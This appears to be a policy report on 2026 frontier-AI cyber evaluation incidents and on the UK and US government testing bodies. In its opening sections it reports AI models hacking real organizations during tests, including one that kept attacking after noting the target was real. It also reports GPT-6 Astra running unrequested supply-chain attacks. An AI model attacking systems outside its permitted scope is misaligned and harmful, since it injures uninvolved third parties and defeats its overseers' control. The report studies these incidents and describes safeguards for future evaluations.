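### The breaches during Irregular's tests

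Such an error came to light in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for cases where Claude had reached the internet. On July 23 it found suspicious transcripts and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents where Claude models had entered the systems of real organizations, and it published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusions.

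All three incidents involved Irregular's test environment. Claude was told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew of the open connection. In the most serious case, a fictional company in the test had the same name as a real website, and Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data.

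The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after writing in its reasoning that the system was real. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped. These differences might mean that newer models behave better, but Anthropic cautions that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison.

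Other developers soon reported similar cases. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet and that one had broken into a real website. OpenAI disclosed this on August 4, along with a separate incident at UK AISI. Meta disclosed its own case on August 5. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that its model had exploited a flaw in an outside company's service, and reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

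Google disclosed its case in September. Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular had notified all four developers in late July and regarded their cases as one issue. Anthropic, however, found the incidents in its own case and notified Irregular on July 27. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga dates the breach by Google's Gemini to May, about four months before Google confirmed it.

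While collecting transcripts in August for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set included a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, which covered about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal use. An initial filter selected 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the four known breaches again and nothing else as severe.

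### Irregular's account and its critics

In its own account, published in August, Irregular said its engineers normally check that a fictional company name does not match a real one, but had missed a little-known website. The test simulated a malicious employee trying to reach a company's database, and the models received the internal addresses of their intended target. In a few runs, they targeted the real website instead. Irregular traced the problem to a single evaluation scenario, which it had since disabled, and stressed that the models had shown no unusual ability, because the website was poorly protected.

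This account explains the incident that several clients had in common, but not everything Anthropic reported. Anthropic's first three incidents each occurred in a different fictional scenario. All three involved an open internet connection, but correcting one company name would not have prevented them all.

Irregular was also slow to say how far the problem extended. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked the firm on August 7 whether other clients were affected, and a spokesperson declined to go into details. The account the firm published gave no total number of incidents, as The Record noted in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* (2026). Irregular wrote that it had waited for all the relevant clients to comment publicly, but Google had not done so. A firm that depends on a few developers has a strong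 reason to let them decide when the public learns of a problem, even when the problem began in the firm's own systems.

### What it takes to run such a test safely

The breaches were rare and hard to find. Anthropic's initial review covered 141,006 runs. Six led to a breach, or about one in 23,500. Before the incidents, Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts after an evaluation. A random 1% sample of these runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six (1 − 0.99^6), and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. The reviewer would still have had to recognize that the target was real.

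A breach is difficult to recognize in a hacking test, where attacks are expected. Irregular found that ordinary security software flagged most of the legitimate activity in its tests as suspicious. The breaches also tended to occur after hundreds of steps. Someone who understands both the test and network security therefore has to configure the monitor to distinguish systems that belong to the exercise from those that don't. This work requires different expertise from designing a task that is hard for a model to solve.

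Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones too. By August 31 it had resumed both. It now asks any outside organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow these practices:

1. Run the test in an isolated environment, with no internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
2. Let the model try to escape that environment under close human supervision before the real test begins.
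3. Check that the task can be solved, because a model that cannot reach its intended target may look for another.
4. State which systems and actions are allowed, and phrase limits as instructions. "Do not access the internet" remains valid even if someone has left a connection open, whereas "you have no internet access" becomes false.
5. Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside the permitted scope.

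Most of these are standard precautions, and their absence suggests that developers and testing firms treated evaluations as harmless. Anthropic concedes that its security drive earlier in the year overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Although the company had hired a specialist, it still needed staff who could inspect the specialist's work.

Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. But real attackers use the internet, and Irregular itself argues that some tests are less realistic without it. Anthropic will still consider tests with internet access if it can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope. An evaluator with weak monitoring may therefore have to settle for a less realistic test, which could understate what the model can do.

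OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular after the incidents, StartupCafe reports. Irregular is one of few firms that offer advanced tests of this kind. With so few firms available, several developers can end up hiring the same one, which makes their separate tests less of a protection against error. In this case, one firm's mistake affected four developers.

Better contracts could limit the damage. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* (2026) notes that a client may be unable to tell whether a fault discovered months later affected its tests, and recommends that evaluators record each run's configuration. Such records would have helped Anthropic, which had no reliable list of the runs with internet access and had to search its transcripts for signs of it.

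In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, including monitoring, preserving evidence and notifying the government. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies also recommend outside auditors and a risk assessment before each evaluation. The Mitiga co-founder objects that the guidance neglects the organizations whose systems the models enter. He counts roughly 30 disclosed cases of unauthorized actions by four developers' models between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His company sells security services, so he has an interest, and the guidance does ask evaluators to coordinate with affected parties.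 But an evaluator can notify a victim only after discovering the breach, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the one in January.

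## The UK AI Security Institute

The British government funds UK AISI, and its staff work inside a government department, so unlike Irregular, it does not have to please paying clients. It still needs developers' permission to test their unreleased models, because no British law gives it the right to see them. For three years, Britain has in effect been testing how much a government can do with money and expertise but no legal power over developers.

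### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in initial funding, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead it. The taskforce was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but it recruited from universities and the companies whose models it would test. Yarin Gal, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, became its research director, and Jade Leung joined from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later led its research.

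The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could not make effective rules for AI until they understood it better. It put both safety and security within the institute's scope. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, was the first director. The directors are now Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell.

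On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the institute would draw on the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defense.

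Critics saw the institute's rebranding as a retreat. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, used its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* to criticize the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw a turn toward military and security uses of frontier models, and warned that the models' own cyber weaknesses could endanger national security. Commenters cited in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* objected that AI safety covers more than security.

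The institute's work seems to have changed little with its new name. Before the renaming, AISI already gave priority to the risks with the greatest potential for harm. It listed misuse, autonomous systems, weak safeguards and effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs, but not bias or discrimination. Critics who wanted tests for bias were therefore asking for work that the institute had not made a priority even under its old name. The institute's social research also continued, and it has since published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science*.

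The institute also continued to address whether people can keep control of AI. In November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote about this question in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, although they were "highly uncertain" about the pace, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

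### Money and people

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues put the institute's budget at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. The newest official staff figure, from the AI minister Narayan's October speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), is also "over a hundred" technical experts. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American center's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget. That implies a British budget of about $80 million, or a little over £60 million, which is close to the January figure.

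On October 24 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the Budget confirmed it a few days later. It is not clear how many years the money will cover. Spread over three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%. If it all came in one year, that year's budget would nearly triple.

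Hiring may be a bigger constraint than money, because other new public bodies will want similar people. The same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that act outside their instructions, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The Budget also funded a new vulnerability center at the NCSC. If these bodies hire from the same small group of specialists, Britain could spend much more on AI security without adding many evaluators.

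### How the institute gets access

Developers give the institute access voluntarily, and some have written agreements with it. Microsoft made one in 2026, and Google DeepMind expanded its partnership through a new memorandum of understanding on research. Such a memorandum usually records what both sides intend to do without legally binding them.

The institute cannot test everything, so it concentrates on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. In its first year it used the amount of computing power used in training as a rough guide, while acknowledging that this could miss dangerous models. It planned to start with quick automated tests across many fields and move to manual testing only where the first results showed a worrying jump. This saves scarce experts for the cases that need them, but if an automated test misses a problem, the institute can end its inquiry too early.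 It listed this as an open scientific question.

Developers have reasons to agree to the institute's tests. The institute can use government information about attackers that companies lack, and it tells developers about weaknesses they can fix before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers can also say publicly that their models were tested. But the institute does not certify models. It considered the science too young for an outside test to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

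In September 2026 developers' cooperation faltered. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of American organizations. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, but wrote that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. He said its "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represent jumps for the whole industry. On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* repeats an American official's explanation that the administration wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. A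 British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

The institute had no legal remedy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. That is a short interruption for a research program, but it can cause a test that has to finish before a release date to miss the deadline.

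When a developer refuses to give the institute access to a model, the institute can sometimes test the public version later, but that version refuses dangerous requests. The institute can also test open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download. It found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models can therefore give the institute some idea of what a closed model could do, but months too late to influence its release. Neither option would have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, which was not on public sale.

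### Inspect and the published research

Other evaluators can use much of what the institute makes, even when they have no access to unreleased models themselves. Its most widely shared product is Inspect, open-source software for writing and running evaluations, which it released in 2024. An evaluator using Inspect works through these steps:

1. Supply a set of tasks, with the correct answers or the conditions for success.
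2. Choose how the model will attempt them. This can be a single prompt, a long conversation, or an agent that runs commands on an isolated computer.
3. Choose a scoring method, such as an exact match or a second model that applies a rubric.
4. Run the tasks. Inspect records every message and action in a log, which the evaluator can read afterwards to see why an attempt failed.

Because the tasks, method and scoring are separate, an evaluator can give the same tasks to another developer's model, or try a better agent, without rewriting the test. This could reduce software mismatches like the one that hampered the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Evaluators must still choose settings that suit each model for a comparison to be fair, but common software makes those choices easier to inspect and repeat.

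Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who give no count of users. They would like Inspect to become the standard for public bodies, non-profits, testing firms and developers, because new firms could then start work more cheaply. But with wide adoption, an undetected fault in Inspect's scoring could affect many evaluators at once, much as Irregular's mistake affected four developers. Open code reduces this danger, since any user can look for faults, but teams that check one another's results would do well to run some of their tests on other software.

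The institute also publishes findings about the field as a whole. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the abilities of many models over time. The comparison of open and closed models helps governments anticipate when dangerous abilities will spread. Open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months through most of 2025, and the lag has since shortened. A government that learns of a dangerous cyber ability in a closed model can now expect it in a downloadable one within about half a year, and anyone with enough skill can remove a downloadable model's safeguards. A company that publishes test results only for its own models would not provide this warning.

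### Zero Energy as a test of usefulness

The strongest recent evidence of what the institute adds is its December 2026 test on Zero Energy, the simulated company network that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every completed run. According to Help Net Security, the American security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate sections for office systems, management and research, and its machines run automated software that tries to detect and block attacks.

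Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without a password for any of the three sections. Its goal was to recover the scrambled form of the research section's main administrator password, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. In earlier tests, AISI's staff had planted a route for the attacker. Zero Energy had no such route, so a model had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about. A third OpenAI model, the older GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

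The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget. The forecast was wrong, although the people who made it had built the test and had followed these models closely for three years. This suggests that even specialists cannot rely on past results to predict when the next jump will come.

The result has important limits:

- No human defenders watched the network or responded to the attack.
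- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organizations use.
- A mistake in a router's settings let the models pose as computers inside the network, so they could skip the intended first step of breaking into its outward-facing machines.

The last of these matters most because, although the models found their own way to the administrator's password, the test did not establish that they could have got past the network's outer defenses. This does not mean the result overstates their ability in general, since AISI thinks better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could all improve on it.

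OpenAI could not have published this result itself, because the institute had built the network and was using it for the first time. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI had already learned as much from its own tests. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had tighter safeguards, with additional vetting for broader access. The findings appeared two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra was released. OpenAI may have seen them earlier, but there is no public evidence that they changed the model or its release.

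The clearer effect was on people who defend computer networks. On the same day, the NCSC warned British organizations that cyber-risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It told them to disconnect systems that do not need the internet, take old systems offline and rehearse their response to an attack. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said that only the urgency of this advice was new. The government also gave Prime Minister Andy Burnham the findings before he called on November 30 for international limits on AI. He had another reason for concern. An attack had just disrupted the benefits system, and he said AI tools had enabled it.

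In an earlier evaluation, reported in September, the institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software they depend on, in 29.2% of simulated runs. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the model invented identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Nobody had asked it to attack these targets. Zero Energy measured what a model can do when told to attack, but this test showed that a model might attack without being told to, which matters to any business that gives an agent an ordinary task.

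### The argument over legal powers

In an October speech, Narayan recalled Britain's first factory inspectors, whom the government appointed in 1833 because earlier laws had achieved little without enforcement. The four inspectors had thousands of mills to cover, but they had a legal right to enter them. The AI Security Institute has no equivalent right to examine a model.

Labour, the current governing party, once planned to make the institute an arm's-length body, a public organization with some independence from ministers. After the 2024 election, Kyle told technology executives that a forthcoming AI bill would do this, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. In March 2025 the government still spoke of legislation on the most powerful systems, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That October,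 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Britain has broadly followed this approach since 2022, but the approach does not settle who should examine a general-purpose model before anyone uses it.

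By October 2026 the government had still not committed to a frontier AI bill. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the infrastructure to build superintelligence and that its copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier language model. A lawyer Breese quoted thought the copyright claim overstated the law, since a developer could use licensed material. Narayan's argument also overlooks the institute's difficulty, which is that the models it most needs to test come from American companies. In his speech a few days later, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

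Burnham went further in November, when he named checks by independent experts as one of four principles for an international agreement. The announcement, 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, offers companies the institute's help with evaluation but gives the institute no new powers. A separate cyber security bill would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but these reports would not cover the abilities of unreleased models.

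An arm's-length institute could publish inconvenient findings with less risk of interference from ministers, but developers could still refuse to let it test their models. A legal right to test models would address those refusals, even if the institute stayed inside a department. Its current position within government does give it influence. Burnham, for example, drew on its advice when he addressed Parliament, then asked it to publish the letter that had briefed him. An institute further from ministers might find it harder to get their attention.

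The best argument for keeping access voluntary is that developers may share more with a partner than with an enforcer. They can give the institute early versions, explain odd results and take advice before they have made firm decisions. A legal duty might lead them to provide only what the law specifies. However, the September interruption weakens this argument, since good relations did not secure access once the White House objected. A sensible law could require a minimum level of access and leave any further access voluntary.

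Even that would have limits for a country that hosts few frontier developers. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company could respond by delaying its release there. Britain also could not easily force an American company to hand over a model if the American government objected. Earlier in 2026, that government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

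Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore want the institute to rely less on early access. They propose that it help develop British testing firms, set requirements for those that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure, and study ways to verify what AI agents do. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms. These plans would give the institute useful work during another interruption, but they would also compete for its technical staff, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them. If the plans drew people away from frontier models, they could also weaken the institute's main asset, because other evaluators value its advice partly for what its staff learn by testing those models before release.

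## The US government's testing center, from 2023 to 2026

Most of the leading developers are American, and the US government has shown it can stop one of them from offering a model to foreigners. But its testing center has a much smaller budget than UK AISI, and other officials decide what happens to its results. The center has changed its name twice in three years.

### Three names for one office

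On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI, and his administration set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the institute had to negotiate for access to their models, as its British counterpart did.

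The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

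Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The institute stayed open, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department kept it within NIST and told it to develop and run evaluations with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. The department also gave it an unusual duty for an evaluator, defending American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

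That duty makes it harder for the center to appear neutral when it compares American models with Chinese ones. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models and that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* replied that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap, and suggested that the center probably had a political agenda. The two measures use different tests, so the disagreement does not prove bias, but readers could at least compare the center's published findings with an independent measure.

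The office's name changed a second time in autumn 2026. By October 12, news reports were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. On September 29, the White House had unveiled an executive order on super intelligence and a voluntary accord with developers, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

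### The agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes arrangements for testing models before release, assessing them afterwards and doing joint research. Developers often give the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards.

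The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret information about weapons or foreign hackers to write realistic tasks and to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. However, developer staff without security clearances may not be allowed to see the questions their model got right.

The center borrows much of this specialized knowledge from other agencies. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government who give feedback on its tests. Evaluators from other agencies can also take part in the tests. A small office could not employ a specialist in every kind of weapon, and a weapons laboratory has little reason to keep a team that knows how to get the best performance out of each new model. TRAINS is therefore a cheap way to combine the two kinds of expertise, although its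 members presumably have other jobs.

By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. If it did them all after the first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month. NIST gave no breakdown by length or subject, so it is unclear how many were deep assessments.

The center also works on evaluation methods. In March 2026 it began a project with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). It is helping the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI before the government buys it. According to NIST's summary, AI 800-3, one of the center's technical papers, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis.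 For example, an evaluator would have to state whether the analysis treats repeated attempts as independent.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the announcement of the May agreements had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website by May 11, and that neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why. A month later the Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, reported that White House officials had told the center to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order. The Journal also reported that the center was still evaluating models internally.

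### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed that order on June 2, 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for testing them. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, while CISA helps defend civilian networks. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, but the order does not mention the center.

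Even this consultation was a late addition. The lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with a draft from May. Its analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), lists the addition of the commerce secretary as one of two notable changes to the section on frontier models. Some officials complained to the Journal that the order assigned a new group work the center was already doing.

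The framework is to work in four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its cyber abilities reach a threshold based on the classified benchmark.
2. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defense officials.
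3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They receive the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement.

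The 30-day limit was a compromise between the May draft, which allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry, who wanted 14. Thirty calendar days include about 20 business days, which is often necessary according to the evaluators' voluntary standard. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offers the government one week is still within the terms of the order.

The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The center has a wider remit, and its voluntary agreements could still cover such a model. Those agreements therefore remain important even if the security agencies do the cyber tests better.

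Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret. The Congressional Research Service had warned in July that the system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It also noted that the order came with no new money, and that gathering sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could make those systems a target. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have dealt with these problems.

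### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

Classifying the benchmark prevents developers from training models on its questions and foreign governments from learning which attacks worry the United States most. However, secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the test. UK AISI disclosed the router mistake in its Zero Energy test. A similar error in a classified test could lead the government to misjudge a model, and only people with clearances could discover it.

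Mingyan Liu raises a related objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026). She argues that the order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside body to catch errors. The NSA shares the job of setting the standard with the Treasury and CISA, so its control is less complete than she implies. But all three belong to the same administration, and the Treasury is unlikely to challenge the NSA on the details of a cyberattack.

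The order's wording leaves the division of duties unclear. One sentence covers the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of results, and the next assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Liu takes this to mean the decision on which models are covered. In a letter to the White House, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, took it to mean the decision on when to share results with developers and researchers. On either reading, the NSA makes a final decision that affects developers, who may not know what test their model passed or failed.

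Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These centers do technical work for government sponsors under long-term contracts, and universities or non-profits run many of them. Her candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national security center run by the non-profit MITRE. They already have secure buildings, relevant staff and experience with the agencies involved. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers they would assess.

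Officials with clearances would still make the final decision. The government buys cloud computing in a similar way: outside assessors examine a service before officials authorize it. Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers both manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since companies have no public standard to meet.

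This proposal would bring university-run laboratories into pre-release testing, where academics are usually absent. It would only partly solve the independence problem, because the assessors would be independent of developers but would rely on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a technical mistake but might hesitate to tell their main customer that its threshold was wrong.

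### Ten million dollars a year

The center received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over the same period, models went from failing simple hacking exercises to breaking into whole simulated networks.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated in July that UK AISI had more than three times the center's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press gives a larger funding gap.

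In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the center in law and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will need closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

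As a rough calculation, if each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million covers 40 people, $20 million covers 80 and $100 million covers 400, with nothing left for computing power. The estimates that Stein and colleagues collected imply a need for roughly 70 to 670 people. The House bill would bring the center only to the bottom of that range, while Obernolte's figure would put it well within the range.

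More money would not solve the hiring problem by itself. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", but also that the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested that they come for limited "tours of duty". The center does have some distinguished staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI and is now the center's head of AI safety, according to Transformer.

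It has had much more trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director while still running the rest of the agency, according to a letter to Lutnick from the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026). The center still had no permanent director in November.

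Such turnover probably hurts an office that depends on voluntary agreements more than it would hurt a regulator. Its leaders negotiate with developers and other parts of the government, and each new director has to rebuild those relationships. In 2026, the center's own department, Commerce, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, but Transformer reports that the center had only a peripheral role in the decision. The center seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic had to take it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but the results had little apparent effect.

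Unlike the British government, the US government has legal power over American developers, at least over exports, but it gave its civilian evaluators little say in how to use that power. Five Democratic senators complained on August 3 that the government's decisions on access to models were "ad hoc and unpredictable". According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that customers who fear an American model could suddenly become unavailable may turn to Chinese ones. They want Congress to put a public testing framework into law.

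### The halt in published evaluations

In early June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments while they put the new order into effect, the Journal reported. Publicly, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and working closely together.

Publication did not stop completely. On July 23, NIST released the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that its developer planned to make downloadable within days. The Decoder reported that the leading American models produced full working attacks in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 produced none. The evaluators also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Officials may have seen little reason to keep these findings secret because the model was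 foreign and would soon be available to anyone.

The framework was finished in August, so the halt should have ended then if it was only meant to last until the framework was ready. But in November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and did not mention when it would resume.

Withholding some results is reasonable, because a detailed report on a new model can help attackers choose which model to use and find weak safeguards. But this risk only justifies removing the dangerous details. UK AISI has also continued to publish results for the same American developers' models, including the Zero Energy findings in December, so the American halt probably keeps less from attackers than it appears to. The halt also deprives researchers of a second set of results to check the British ones against.

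Members of both parties objected. Budd wrote on June 26, before the questions that the Associated Press dates to August. He argued that by publishing its work, the center helps other researchers and warns American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. He accepted that the NSA should take a leading role in assessing threats, but wanted the center to work alongside it and publish where possible.

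Khanna's letter of August 13 focused on Chinese propaganda. The administration's own 2025 AI Action Plan had directed the center to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna cited reports that the center's latest evaluations omitted this subject. He asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 the omission, the blocked reports and the changes of leadership. The reports that Budd and Khanna discuss all concern Chinese models, which suggests that little of the center's work on American models had reached the public even before June.

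### Reporting to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters summary of reporting by The Information, carried by CNA. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center, so their involvement would predate both the order and the halt.

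On November 8, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It is unclear whether the three officials have formally changed jobs.

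Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, criticizes what he sees as a broader effort to treat model safety as a matter of national security, which justifies secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An informal reporting line adds to both concerns, because Congress and the public cannot easily find out who gave an instruction.

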